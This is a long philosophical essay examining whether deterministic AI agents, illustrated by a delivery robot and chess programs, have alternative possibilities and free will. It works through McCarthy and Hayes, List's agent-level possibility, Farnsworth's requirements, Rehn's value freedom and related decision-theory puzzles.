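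Suppose the robot has to choose a chess move. It broadcasts that several moves are available, then works out where they lead. Until it finishes, it does not know which move it will make, but it knows that it will make the one it judges best. Blum and Blum conclude that a deterministic robot in a deterministic world can rightly believe in its own free will. They attribute the feeling of freedom to the robot's recognition that it has choices and must deliberate to settle them, not to unpredictability.

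Blum and Blum define free will as the ability to violate physics, which nothing has, and the *exercise* of free will as choosing the option that seems to have the greatest utility. A robot would be wrong to believe that it could violate physics, but it could rightly believe that it had several options, that it had not yet settled on one, and that its own evaluation would decide the matter. Their argument supports only this second belief.

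An agent's ignorance of its coming decision is also not enough to make an option real. If somebody has clamped the robot's wheels and its sensors have not detected this, the robot may still be working out whether to climb the hill, without knowing what it will decide, but it cannot climb the hill. Its ignorance explains why it treats the climb as an option, but we need something like McCarthy and Hayes's test to find out whether the climb would succeed. If options are open only because the decision is unknown, they may also be open to the robot but not to somebody else, since an observer who ran a copy of the program on a faster computer would know the robot's decision while the robot was still deliberating.

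### An agent uncertain about its own policy

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this kind of ignorance. It starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's ideal agent, which considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight and plans for the highest expected reward. AIXI treats itself as separate from its environment. In the paper's framework, MUPI, each of the agent's hypotheses describes a whole universe, including the agent and its future actions.

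This small version uses the delivery robot's numbers and omits the option of waiting. Each universe is deterministic, and its weight is the probability the robot assigns to it before deciding.

| Universe | What the robot does | What happens | Value | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Delivers now | The parcel arrives on time | 1.0 | 0.300 |
| 2 | Delivers now | The delivery fails | 0 | 0.200 |
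| 3 | Charges first | The parcel arrives late | 0.8 | 0.475 |
| 4 | Charges first | The delivery fails | 0 | 0.025 |

To evaluate an action, the robot keeps only the universes in which it takes that action, rescales their weights to add up to 1 and averages their values. For "deliver now", universes 1 and 2 get weights of 0.6 and 0.4, which gives 0.60. For "charge first", universes 3 and 4 get 0.95 and 0.05, which gives 0.76. The robot charges and then discards universes 1 and 2. Meulemans and colleagues say that such an agent acts as if it were deciding which universe to live in, although it was in one particular universe all along.

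They offer this as a model of compatibilist free will. The true universe determines what is physically possible, but several actions are "agentially possible" because the agent is uncertain which universe it is in and which policy it is running. The term is List's, but he derives agent-level possibility from a coarser description of the agent rather than from the agent's uncertainty.

Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, is also uncertain about its own policy, so it has several agentially possible actions. But it keeps its beliefs about its policy separate from its beliefs about the environment, so it cannot learn about the world from its own actions, whereas a MUPI agent can.

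This matters when an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Suppose mutual cooperation earns each player 2 and mutual defection earns each 1, while a lone defector earns 3 and the other player 0. An agent with separate beliefs assigns its copy the same probability *p* of cooperating whichever move it makes itself. It expects 2*p* from cooperating and 3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 2*p* + 1 from defecting, so it defects. A MUPI agent that recognises the copy expects it to make the same move. It therefore expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates. Both agents regard the same two actions as possible but expect different results from them.

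Using one's own action as evidence can lead an agent to choose badly, however. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes an AI stock trader that will lose $150 million if there is a scandal at a certain company. A researcher who knows whether there is a scandal, and can predict the trader perfectly, demands $100 million only if there is no scandal and the trader will pay, or if there is a scandal and the trader will refuse. The trader reasons that it will lose $100 million if it pays and $150 million if it refuses, so it pays. But paying is only evidence that there is no scandal and does nothing to prevent one.

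Defining an agent's possible actions as those it is uncertain whether it will take raises another difficulty. Meulemans and colleagues prove that if the agent includes the true universe among its hypotheses and gives it some weight, its predictions converge on the truth, including its predictions of its own actions. If its policy is deterministic, the probability it assigns to the action it rejects therefore shrinks towards zero. A robot that had charged a thousand times in the same situation would regard delivering as barely possible, even if its battery, its motors and the hill were the same as on the first day. It would have learned about its habits without losing any of its ability to drive uphill.

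### When an agent can predict itself too well

MUPI requires a "grain of uncertainty", meaning that the agent never gives any of its actions a probability of zero. Without this, it could not evaluate an action it was certain not to take. The probability of an outcome *B* given an action *A* is the probability of both divided by the probability of *A*. If the agent is certain that it won't do *A*, this is 0/0, which is undefined.

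Soares and Fallenstein doubt that adding a little uncertainty is a satisfactory solution. Suppose an agent is almost certain to take the worse of two actions, and would take the better one only if cosmic rays had damaged its circuits. When it considers the better action, it must also suppose that it is damaged and would give up a lot to be reset, so the better action may look worse. The agent has worked out what would probably be true if it were found to take the action, but it needed to work out what the action would lead to.

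An agent that reasons by logical proof can get into worse trouble. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this with the "five-and-ten problem". An agent that cares only about money can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It knows its own program and its universe's program, which pays out whatever the agent takes. It searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the 5, I get *x*, and if I take the 10, I get *y*". If it finds one in which *x* is greater than *y*, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10.

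One would expect it to take the 10, but with enough time to search, it takes the 5. Let *P* be the statement "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0". The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that there is a proof of *P*. The agent will find it and, since 5 is greater than 0, take the 5.
2. The agent then gets 5, so the first half of *P* is true.
3. The agent does not take the 10. In standard logic, an "if" statement with a false condition is true whatever follows it, so the second half of *P* is true as well.
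4. Therefore, if *P* is provable, *P* is true. The agent can prove this itself, because it knows both programs.
5. Löb's theorem states that if one can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true", one can prove *P*.
6. So there is a proof of *P*. The agent finds it and takes the 5.

The agent rejects the $10 bill because it has proved that taking it would earn nothing, and the proof works only because the agent rejects the $10 bill. More thought doesn't help, since logicians count an "if-then" statement as true whenever its "if" part is false. The delivery robot could likewise "prove" that delivering now would destroy the parcel, given that it isn't going to deliver now. Demski and Garrabrant admit that their agent is slightly rigged, because finding a proof can only lead it to take the $5 bill. If an agent instead acted on the first proof it found about both bills, its choice would depend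 on the order in which it searched.

McCarthy and Hayes avoid this particular error by disconnecting the agent from the universe. If we then feed the universe the signal "10", the payoff is 10, and we don't have to suppose anything about why the agent would send that signal. Soares and Fallenstein describe the modern version of this method, computer scientist Judea Pearl's "causal intervention". In a diagram of causes and effects, we cut the links between an action and its causes, set the action to the value we want to test and follow the effects.

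But this method requires us to treat the action as a single item, although many transistors produce it. If some options take so much computation that the machine might overheat, a diagram that leaves out the transistors may not show the danger. The method also doesn't represent the link between an agent and its exact copy, since cutting one agent's output leaves the other's unchanged. Soares and Fallenstein think we still lack a satisfactory theory of what would happen if a deterministic program did something it doesn't do. Practical planners like the delivery robot avoid the five-and-ten problem because their models predict the results of each action without predicting which one the planner will choose.

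### Two chess programs

List refers to Christopher Taylor and Dennett's (2002) "broad" sense of possibility, in which agents have alternatives even in a deterministic world. Taylor and Dennett illustrate it with two chess programs that play each other repeatedly on one computer. A pseudorandom generator varies their play, so the games differ, but the whole series repeats move for move if it is restarted from the same state. Dennett uses the example again in *Freedom Evolves* (2003).

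Suppose that one of the programs loses a game in which it did not castle. If we keep every bit in the computer exactly as it was, the program could not have castled, and neither program could have made any move other than the ones it made. Taylor and Dennett think this tells us nothing useful about the program. We learn more by looking at very similar games, such as ones with a few different digits from the generator. If the program castles in some of them, it could have castled in this one. A program with no routine for castling would not castle in any of them.

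Unlike the automaton test, this one depends on what the agent is like, because we leave the program connected and vary its circumstances slightly. We have to decide which variations are small enough. If a program castled only after an engineer had rewritten half its code, we would hardly say it could castle before the rewrite.

Dennett also argues that determinism does not make everything inevitable, since some creatures can foresee harm and avoid it. McCarthy agrees that free will evolved but distinguishes it from avoidance. If a species evolves a blink reflex, its members can avoid some eye injuries without choosing anything. An animal that weighed the risk to its eyes before going through bushes would be choosing.

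### The same past and the same laws

An incompatibilist can accept all of these results and still deny that the robot could have done otherwise. McCarthy and Hayes show what would have happened if the controller had sent another signal, and Taylor and Dennett show what would have happened if the computer had been in a slightly different state. But given its actual state and program, the controller could not have sent another signal. Van Inwagen illustrates his argument from the past and the laws of nature with a judge who deliberates carefully and does not raise a hand. If determinism is true, the judge could not have raised it, even with an arm in working order.

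The accounts based on ignorance face a similar objection, because not knowing which way a coin landed doesn't give it two ways to have landed. Tononi and colleagues discuss Dennett and other compatibilists as preserving free will by redefining it. As they present Dennett's view, free will is a "user illusion" that helps people function in complex societies.

Compatibilists can reply that claims about ability have never required holding every circumstance fixed. A parked car can do 150 km/h, although it cannot do so while parked with the engine off. If "can" applied only to the exact state of the world, it would mean the same as "does", which is the notion that McCarthy and Hayes found superfluous. That notion would also be useless for learning. They point out that a program learns from its mistakes by accepting statements such as "if I had done that, I would have succeeded", which are about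 actions it did not take. Making the program partly random would not help either. McCarthy sides with those who think that chance, quantum or otherwise, makes no difference to free will.

This reply is convincing about the everyday meaning of "can", but it doesn't settle whether a choice is free in the sense that responsibility requires. McCarthy doesn't try to settle that, and he sets aside praise and blame because he thinks they need further structure.

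Compatibilists have a better argument in cases of compulsion, which their tests can identify without appealing to indeterminism. Blum and Blum describe a robot with an extra processor whose messages can have infinite weight, so that an outside operator can override any decision. They do not count decisions made under such control as autonomous. Suppose the delivery robot's owner installs such an override to make it charge whenever the battery is below 20%. At 15%, both this robot and the original charge. Cutting the lines to the motors doesn't distinguish the two, because both sets of motors could climb the hill. But if we raise the predicted chance of a successful delivery to 0.8, the original robot sets off and the one with the override still charges. The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold a compatibilist view in which this sort of responsiveness to reasons matters most.

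An incompatibilist will answer, correctly, that each robot could send only one signal in the state it was in. This matters for Farnsworth's R2, which requires more than one option to have a non-zero probability of being enacted. The original robot may assign "deliver now" a non-zero probability in its own model, and so may an observer who doesn't know the robot's exact state, but given that state the probability is zero. Whether the robot meets R2 therefore depends on whether we should hold the exact state fixed when we ask what an agent can do.

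## Alternatives at the level of the agent

Given its exact state and sensor readings, the delivery robot can only charge. List argues that when we ask what an agent can do, we should hold fixed its beliefs, goals and surroundings, as our best theory of its behaviour describes them, rather than its exact state. More than one action may be consistent with that description.

In *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, List (2012) accepts that a free agent must be able to do otherwise and that determinism leaves only one physically possible future. He denies that the agent therefore has only one possible action.

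List also rejects two easier replies to the incompatibilist. One is that an agent could have done otherwise if it would have succeeded had it tried, but this counts a person as able even when an obsession rules out trying. The other is that a general disposition is enough, but a pianist who normally plays a Beethoven sonata flawlessly and freezes at an audition has the disposition, yet can do little to exercise it there. List requires the other action to be possible outright. He suggests that Taylor and Dennett's appeal to very similar situations may seem ad hoc, whereas his own account counts all situations that share a macro-state.

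### Two micro-states in one macro-state

A macro-state is a group of micro-states that a coarser description does not distinguish. For example, many arrangements of molecules have the same temperature. A system's micro-state determines its macro-state, but not the other way round. If σ is the function that assigns a macro-state to each micro-state, then in the smallest useful example two micro-states, *m*₁ and *m*₂, have the same macro-state A, so σ(*m*₁) = σ(*m*₂) = A.

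| Micro-state now | Macro-state now | Next micro-state | Next macro-state |
|---|---|---|---|
| *m*₁ | A | *m*₃ | B |
| *m*₂ | A | *m*₄ | C |

Each micro-state has at most one successor, so the system is deterministic at the micro-level. If it is in *m*₁, only B can follow. But the macro-state A can lead to either B or C, so the system is indeterministic at the macro-level.

List's definition of agent-level possibility covers the past as well as the present. An action is possible for an agent at a given time if the agent performs it in at least one possible history whose macro-states match the actual ones up to that time. Suppose the system could reach *m*₁ only from a macro-state D, and *m*₂ only from a macro-state E. The macro-level past would then determine whether B or C came next, so there would be no branching, even though A alone is compatible with both.

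One could object that B and C both seem possible only because we don't know the micro-state. List replies in *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will* that macro-level indeterminism concerns what the macro-state determines, so facts about the micro-state don't contradict it. He adds that there may be no lowest level to settle the question. He and Marcus Pivato have described a hypothetical world with endless levels, where the even-numbered levels are deterministic and the odd-numbered ones are indeterministic. This second reply doesn't help much with a computer program, because we can inspect a level at which we know the program is deterministic.

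Farnsworth uses List's result to meet R2, his requirement that more than one option have a non-zero probability of being enacted. Suppose a system in A is in *m*₁ seven times out of ten. R2 holds given A, because B has a probability of 0.7 and C has a probability of 0.3, but it fails given *m*₁, because B then has a probability of 1.

Farnsworth describes the agent as having a choice of which micro-history to "ride" into the next moment, which is misleading because the agent is already in one of the two micro-states and cannot switch. He also equates his *Q*, the state of the automaton, with List's agent-level state, although his function *U* gives exactly one next *Q* for each *Q* and stimulus. He seems to notice the difficulty, since he remarks that List's result does not necessarily make *Q* indeterminate. For R2 to hold for a deterministic program, the agent-level state must be coarser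 than *Q*.

### Program states and beliefs

As in the table, one program state in a computer corresponds to many physical states, because voltages vary slightly all the time, but this variation produces no branching. If a circuit treats anything below 0.8 volts as a 0, the next program state is the same whether a wire carries 0.1 or 0.4 volts, because engineers design the circuit to make such differences irrelevant. In the toy model, *m*₃ and *m*₄ would both belong to B. The philosopher of physics Jeremy Butterfield would say that the micro-level and macro-level dynamics "mesh".

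List identifies the micro-level of an AI system with the binary operations in its logic gates, and the macro-level with its cognitive and agentive processes. Any branching must therefore appear when we move from program states to beliefs and goals.

Suppose the delivery robot's predicted chance of getting up the hill is 0.60 at 15% charge and 0.80 at 18%, while charging first scores 0.76 in both cases.

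| Program state | Described by beliefs and goals | Score for delivering now | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery at 15% | Believes its battery is low, wants to deliver on time | 0.60 | Charges |
| Battery at 18% | Believes its battery is low, wants to deliver on time | 0.80 | Sets off |

Both actions are consistent with the description in the middle column, provided the robot's earlier history is also the same at that level. By List's definition, a robot with 15% charge can therefore deliver now. But if we describe the robot's beliefs slightly better, by adding that it puts its chance of success at 0.60, only charging is consistent with the description.

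We have no such improved description of human beings. List points out that genes, upbringing and social background explain only part of the variation in people's behaviour, and he sees little reason to expect a deterministic psychology. The best theories of decision-making also allow people to act against their preferences. The robot's "psychology", however, is complete. It consists of probabilities, values and the rule of taking the highest score, and an engineer can read all of them.

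List concedes that determinism at the level of agency would refute the kind of free will he defends. If the best agent-level theory of the robot includes its scores, the robot is deterministic at that level too. It would gain alternatives if it sometimes failed to do what it judged best, but it would be odd for such failures to make it free.

List may be able to answer this, because he also explains agent-level indeterminism as the availability of options. On this reading, it means only that the agent has more than one option. The robot's set of options has three members (deliver, charge and wait), and its scoring rule picks one without removing the others. This differs from the branching in the toy model, where the macro-level past doesn't settle what happens next. The robot can have three options in this sense even though its beliefs, values and rule together allow only one action.

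### Whether the agent picks the branch

Branching also raises what philosophers call the problem of luck. If an agent's entire psychology is consistent with both A and B, and the agent does A, it is hard to see why A is the agent's doing rather than an accident.

List answers that what is possible for an agent differs from what the agent has reason to do. An agent controls its choice of A if it endorses A and chooses on that basis, if it could have chosen something else, and if its intention made the difference to what it did. Luther, for example, could have recanted, but only reaffirming his criticism fitted his beliefs and values.

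This works for Luther because we can imagine him giving way under pressure, but it works less well for the robot. The difference between 15% and 18% charge bears on the robot's reasons because it changes the predicted chance of success. When a fuller description of those reasons includes the exact charge, the branching disappears. If two options have equal scores and the program breaks the tie by whether its clock shows an odd or even number of milliseconds, the branching remains even in a full description of the robot's beliefs and goals, but only because the choice depends on the clock rather than on the robot's reasons.

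Branching is also common in systems that nobody would say make choices. A weather map gives the temperature, pressure and wind at a limited number of points. Many arrangements of the air fit the same map, and only some of them lead to rain tomorrow. Even if physics is deterministic, the weather has several possible futures at the level of the map. List himself notes that his model can represent how chance arises in a deterministic world, as in statistical mechanics.

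So the toy model alone cannot distinguish an agent from a weather system. List (2023) says in *Agential possibilities* that agency requires forks among which an agent can choose, not merely different outcomes of a random process. The weather doesn't meet this requirement, since meteorologists explain rain without supposing that a pressure system considers alternatives or has preferences.

### Holding the physical past fixed

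In *Compatibilist Libertarianism*, Wright (2022) accepts that List's model is coherent but denies that it captures what we ordinarily mean by "can". He imagines a deterministic machine that fires atoms at a slit. A red light comes on if an atom gets through, and a green light comes on if it hits the surrounding surface. Both lights are possible at the macro-level because small differences between firings affect the result. But suppose a detector measures an atom after its release and shows that it will go through. Wright finds it very hard to maintain that the green light could still come on this time.

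He applies the same reasoning to people. Suppose that on Friday night in London, you think you could visit a friend in Manchester the next day, but you end up staying home to work. If determinism is true, the atoms of your body were always going to be in London on Saturday, and you could not have gone to Manchester without your body.

Birch (2020), in *Free Will and the Cross-Level Consequence Argument*, locates the difficulty in List's definition. By holding only the agent-level past fixed, the definition assumes that the physical past does not limit what an agent can do, which is exactly what an incompatibilist disputes. Birch proposes that an action is possible for an agent only if it is possible at both levels. In the toy model, C would then be impossible for a system in *m*₁. He goes on to reconstruct van Inwagen's argument across the two levels:

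1. If determinism is true, the initial physical state of the universe, the laws of physics and the mapping from physical to agent-level states together entail what the agent does.
2. It is not possible for the agent that any of these three be different.
3. So it is not possible for the agent to do otherwise.

Birch admits that a compatibilist can avoid his conclusion by rejecting his link between the levels. But he thinks many compatibilists will want to keep it, because they accept that nobody can do what is physically impossible. Galeazzi and Rendsvig, in *On the Foundations of the Problem of Free Will*, likewise find List's model formally consistent but philosophically inadequate.

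List defends his definition partly by appeal to the linguist Angelika Kratzer, who holds that "can" always means "can, in view of" something. A person can get from London to Paris by plane in view of the available transport, but perhaps not in view of their bank balance. List argues that when we say Brutus could have chosen not to murder Caesar, we mean in view of his capacities as an agent, not the full physical history of the world.

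This is probably right about most conversations, but it doesn't show that the agent's capacities are what matters for free will. Birch and Wright have shown that List needs a separate reason for setting aside the physical past. His reason comes from how we explain what agents do.

### Explanations that presuppose options

List imagines two taxi rides on consecutive days, one to Victoria Station and one to King's Cross, with different drivers. Each driver takes the passenger to the right place. A physical account of the two journeys would be enormously complicated and would probably miss what they have in common. If we say that each driver understood the request and had a reason to fulfil it, we can explain both rides and predict the next ride.

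Such explanations assume that the agent had options. As List observes, we usually want to know why an agent did one thing rather than another, such as why a self-driving car drove on at a junction rather than stopping. Rejected options matter too, because in decision theory, adding or removing an option the agent would never take can change the predicted choice.

From this, List builds what he calls an indispensability argument. Its first premise is that our best explanations of human behaviour have to depict people as agents with alternatives. The second is that we may provisionally treat something as real if our best explanations need it and it is compatible with the rest of science. Physicists believe in fields for similar reasons. Unemployment does not appear in quantum mechanics either, but it would be absurd to conclude that it does not exist.

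The philosopher Gideon Rosen has asked whether these explanations need real options or only options that the agent believes it has. List answers that decision theorists distinguish the two. They use the term "consideration set" for the available options that a decision-maker attends to, which implies that there are other available options that the decision-maker does not attend to.

Rosen's question is harder to dismiss for the delivery robot. We can explain why the robot charged by pointing out that its self-model lists "deliver now" and that it gave that option a lower score. We may also want to say that it overlooked an option, such as handing its parcel to another robot. McCarthy and Hayes's test gives that claim an objective meaning, since suitable motor commands would have achieved the handover. Neither the explanation nor the claim requires the robot's future to branch.

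### The chess computer and the thermostat

If explaining something in terms of options were enough, free will would be very common. We can say that a thermostat "believes" the room is too cold, "wants" it warmer and "chooses" to turn on the heating. We can describe the chess computer this way just as easily.

This is why List counts a system as a choosing agent only if viewing it that way explains its behavior clearly better than we could without doing so. The thermostat fails this test, because we lose nothing by describing it as a device that switches on below one temperature and off above another. In List's view, the chess computer fails too, because a rule that takes each board position to the next would explain its behavior just as well.

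But List concedes in a footnote that if we need the original objective function to define the rule, we have arguably not got rid of the choice. This doubt seems justified, because such a rule exists for every deterministic program, so its existence alone cannot count against free will. The rule counts against it only if we can write the rule down and use it without referring to the program's goal. We can do this for noughts and crosses by listing the positions and the replies. Chess has far too many positions to list, so in practice we have to say that the program makes the move with the highest score. By List's own test, then, a strong chess program may come closer to choosing than he allows.

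The planning version of the delivery robot is an intermediate case. A computer could easily store the full table of the robot's responses, but the description in terms of predictions and values is shorter and still applies if the goal changes. That makes it the better explanation, though perhaps not "clearly" better in List's sense, as he doesn't say how large the advantage must be. He accepts that judgments of free will may come in degrees.

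### When other explanations improve

List's test seems to make free will depend on how much we know. He says that if an AI system is so complex that we can't practically explain it without referring to beliefs and goals, we may be warranted in attributing free will to it, as we are with people. Suppose engineers later develop a tool that quickly explains and predicts every action of such a system from its circuits. The system would apparently lose its free will even though it hadn't changed.

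List avoids this result by treating explanation as evidence. A driving licence indicates that its holder can drive, but it isn't what makes them able to. Similarly, the success of agent-level explanations indicates that a system is an agent, but doesn't make it one. The engineers' tool could then show that we had been wrong about the system, but it could not remove a capacity the system had. List differs here from Dennett, who sometimes treats being an agent as being usefully predictable as one.

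This reply is more convincing for agency than for alternatives. A system could have internal states that work as beliefs and goals whether or not anyone had explained it. But for alternatives, List says that what matters is whether the system is "best explained" as an agent capable of choosing. Apart from branching, which weather also has, he doesn't identify any fact about the system that this explanation would be evidence for.

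We might also still need the old explanation once we have the new tool. List concludes that even if neuroscientists reduced psychology to physics, free will would be in danger only if we then stopped using psychological descriptions altogether. Understanding how a higher-level phenomenon arises does not abolish it. By this standard, the engineers would have to show that we no longer needed to describe the system in terms of beliefs and goals, which is much harder than predicting its actions.

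List also gives a mathematical reason to expect any such reduction to fail for people. If a physical system has infinitely many possible states, there are uncountably many sets of states. A language has only countably many finite expressions, so almost none of these sets can be defined in physical terms. The set of states that realise a particular belief is therefore unlikely to have a physical definition.

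The argument does not apply to digital computers described by their logic gates, which is the level List chooses for them. A machine with *n* bits of memory has finitely many states (2^*n*), so we can in principle define any macro-state by listing its members. For the delivery robot, an engineer could list all the program states in which it "believes its battery is low". For a large AI system, the list would be too long to write out in practice, but better tools may find a shorter description. As far as this argument shows, agent-level explanations are therefore less secure for computers than for people.

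### Free will without moral responsibility

*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, a critique of List, argues that his conditions describe only "functional autonomy", a system's ability to choose and adapt without human intervention at the time. To call this free will, the critique warns, would help developers to avoid blame by saying that the system decided and they did not. It proposes three levels:

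| Level | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Functional autonomy | Pursuing fixed goals flexibly, as a self-driving car does |
| Strong free will | Also being able to revise one's ultimate goals in the light of values, which is said to need conscious experience and emotions such as guilt |
| Moral responsibility | Also being sensitive to norms and able to reflect on reasons |

The critique places all current AI systems at the first level, so people remain responsible for what these systems do. Its claim that List rejects emergence is less reliable, because he explicitly defends free will as an emergent phenomenon.

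List treats free will as a descriptive notion, which we use to explain behaviour, and moral responsibility as a normative one. He holds that responsibility requires both free will and the capacity for moral thinking. Great apes plausibly have free will, he says, but non-human animals largely lack the capacity for moral thinking. A self-driving car could also meet his three conditions for free will without being a fit subject for blame, and its developers could not excuse themselves just by showing that it met them. He still objects to the label "functional free will", which Martela uses when applying List's conditions to language-model agents, because it suggests that there is a superior, physical kind.

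The separation answers the charge about developers, but Wright objects that even if our best theories commit us to agent-level alternatives, these may not be the alternatives that responsibility requires. Economists and psychologists posit options to explain what people do, and their theories can succeed at this whether or not anyone deserves blame. Similarly, an anthropologist can explain a religious practice by its participants' beliefs without justifying the practice. List told Wright in correspondence that responsibility is a matter for the agent level, so we should assess its conditions there. Wright agrees that we hold agents responsible and not particles, but replies that being responsible may still require a physically open future, and that nothing in List's argument rules this out.

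## Selecting by calculation, by chance and unpredictably

Farnsworth's R2 requires that the agent have a non-zero probability of enacting more than one option. His R3 requires an internal means of choosing that is not merely random. The free-will machine seems unable to meet both. Its selector always takes the option with the highest score, so if charging scores 0.76, delivering now 0.60 and waiting 0.20, the delivery robot charges with a probability of 1. Letting it sometimes take another option for no reason would satisfy R2 but violate R3.

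Farnsworth excludes randomness because we could not reasonably hold an agent responsible for an act ultimately caused by a quantum fluctuation or thermal noise. On his account, an agent acts wilfully when its actions make outcomes that improve its own functioning more probable, which lowers the entropy of what happens. Entropy measures uncertainty, here in bits, and a fair coin toss has one bit. Improving the selector therefore makes it clearer that the agent has a will by this test, but makes the agent do worse on R2.

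### Where a second probability could come from

Any probability that the robot or an observer gives to delivering now, before the calculation is finished, reflects only their ignorance of the result.

An agent's goals can also change. Before introducing R1 to R6, Farnsworth defines free will by five conditions. The last is that in similar circumstances the agent may act otherwise because it has a different internally generated will. If the value of a late parcel rose and fell over a month, the delivery robot would sometimes charge and sometimes deliver. But on any given day, that value is part of the robot's state, and only one action has a probability above zero.

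If two options tie and the robot breaks the tie at random, each has a real chance of being selected. For example, charging and delivering would score the same if a late parcel were worth about 0.63. R2 would then hold, but the selection would be random, and the robot would be free only when it had no reason to prefer either option.

The remaining option is List's macro-level description, which leaves several actions possible because it omits the exact state. For the delivery robot, several actions remain possible only if the description also omits the scores.

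It may be better to drop the probabilities. Farnsworth's five conditions don't mention probability; they require "viable alternative actions" and an agent that is unconstrained in exercising two or more of them. If the robot's wheels turn and its battery would last, delivering now is a viable alternative, and the robot rejects it because of its score, not an obstacle. R2 and R3 are then compatible, but R2 no longer offers an incompatibilist anything, because the robot's exact state still allows only one action.

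### Learning the best response

An agent that learns may start with several probable responses and end with one. Farnsworth describes this with a rule for the probability *r*ᵢ of making response *i* in an unchanging environment:

change in *r*ᵢ = *a* · *r*ᵢ · (rewardᵢ − average reward)

Here *a* is the learning rate, and the average weights each reward by the current probability of the response that earns it. Suppose *a* is 0.1 and the agent has two responses, each with a probability of 0.5, that earn rewards of 1 and 0. The average reward is 0.5, so the probability of the better response rises by 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025, to 0.525.

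| Rounds | Probability of the better response | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 bit |
| 20 | 0.89 | 0.51 bits |
| 45 | 0.99 | 0.08 bits |

Farnsworth gives the final uncertainty as zero, though under the rule it only approaches zero. After 200 rounds, the worse response has a probability of less than one in a billion. R2 still holds, but it would be strange if the agent's freedom depended on so small a probability.

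It would also be strange to say that learning had made the agent less free. At the start, it didn't know which response was better, so it selected by chance and made the worse one half the time. By the end, its response depended on what each option earned, which is a gain by R3.

The agent has also become slower to adapt, because the change in *r*ᵢ is proportional to *r*ᵢ and a response with a very low probability therefore recovers slowly. If the two rewards swapped after 45 rounds, the agent would need about 48 more to return to even odds. If a probability had reached exactly zero, that response would never return, however large its reward became. A little remaining chance therefore helps an agent learn when its environment may change, though it is not useful as a way of choosing.

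In a varying environment, the agent has to learn the best response to each situation. Farnsworth measures its success by the mutual information between its situations and its responses, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Suppose a robot's battery is low half the time and full the other half, and the best response is to charge when it is low and deliver when it is full. A trained robot and a robot that tosses a coin both charge half the time, so the responses of each have an entropy of one bit. But the mutual information is one bit for the trained robot, which chooses its response according to the battery level, and zero for the robot that tosses a coin.

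### Value freedom

Rehn treats uncertainty as a measure of freedom. He distinguishes "physical freedom", the absence of a cause, from "value freedom", which depends on how an agent values its options, and he thinks that people usually mean the second when they call a choice free. To calculate it, he converts the action values *Q* into proportions with the softmax function and takes the entropy of the result:

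*P*(*a*ᵢ) = exp(*Q*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*Q*ⱼ)

*H* = −Σᵢ *P*(*a*ᵢ) log₂ *P*(*a*ᵢ)

The proportions need not be the chances that anything will happen. An agent that always takes the action with the highest value has the same value freedom as one that samples its actions at random in these proportions. The table shows the proportions for the delivery robot, with its usual scores and with those scores multiplied by ten.

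| Option | Score | Proportion | Score × 10 | Proportion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver now | 0.60 | 35% | 6.0 | 17% |
| Charge first | 0.76 | 41% | 7.6 | 83% |
| Wait | 0.20 | 24% | 2.0 | 0.3% |
| Value freedom | | 1.55 bits | | 0.68 bits |

The maximum for three options is 1.58 bits, so with its usual scores the robot counts as almost as free as it could be. Multiplying the scores by ten more than halves the figure, although the robot still charges and would do so for the same reasons. The multiplication only changes the units, like counting in pence instead of pounds. Rehn acknowledges in a footnote that softmax depends on the scale but sets the problem aside.

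The measure needs a fixed unit for how much is at stake, and nothing in the robot's program provides one that would allow a comparison with another robot. We could remove the effect of scale by always setting the best option to 1 and the worst to 0, but with two options, every choice other than a tie would then have the same value freedom, whether the agent slightly preferred meatballs to herring or faced death for choosing wrongly.

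The measure does capture the difference between a free choice and a forced one. Rehn imagines that you are sitting on a lawn and somebody asks you to raise your left arm if you like. Both options are worth the same to you, so your value freedom is one bit. If you are standing at the edge of a cliff and somebody threatens to push you off unless you raise your arm, your value freedom drops to less than a tenth of a bit. Very large rewards have the same effect as threats. On this view, you have freedom of opinion when what you think doesn't affect whether you are imprisoned or promoted.

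Rehn also explains why an agent might want value freedom. If several options look about equally good, the agent can learn by trying one it knows less about, with little risk.

An obvious objection is that people can be quite sure what they want and still feel free. Rehn describes a diner who has no preference, then settles on meatballs and is annoyed when the waiter recommends herring. Rehn replies that little depends on the choice, so value freedom is still fairly high, and that the diner remembers having been indifferent. This reply works for the diner but not for Luther. When Luther refused to recant, he had a great deal at stake and no doubt about his choice, so by this measure he was hardly free at all.

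The figure also depends on how we list the options. If the charging point has two identical sockets and the robot lists each as a separate option with a score of 0.76, its value freedom rises from 1.55 to 1.97 bits. A poor chess program can also have the same average value freedom as a strong one, because the measure does not depend on whether the scores are accurate. Rehn therefore thinks that people also consider how different the outcomes are, how competent the agent is to judge them and how free its earlier choices were.

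Durham (2020), in *A Formal Model for Adaptive Free Choice in Complex Systems*, represents each option by a probability distribution over the states it may lead to. An option is freer the more its possible outcomes differ from those of the nearest alternative, the more reliable its outcome is, and the longer the agent spends processing the options. Choosing between a carrot and a pepper is freer than choosing between two nearly identical carrots, but it would not be a choice at all if carrots often turned into peppers after being selected.

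Durham and Rehn can both be right about a choice between two very different holidays that promise equal pleasure, because the outcomes are far apart and the values are close. They disagree about the carrots, a choice that Rehn's entropy alone would rate as maximally free. Durham also calculates an agent's free will by multiplying the freedom of its separate choices, so a single choice between identical options would reduce the total to zero. Neither measure shows that a system chooses. Durham assumes a capacity for choice, and Rehn allows that even an insect or a chess computer has value freedom if it evaluates options and selects among them.

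### Chance in the list of options

Chance might do less harm if it entered before the selection. Sanchis (2018), in *A Model of Free Will for Artificial Entities*, describes a family of "two-stage models" that goes back to William James. In these models, the agent first generates possibilities, some of them perhaps at random, and then chooses among them without any further role for chance.

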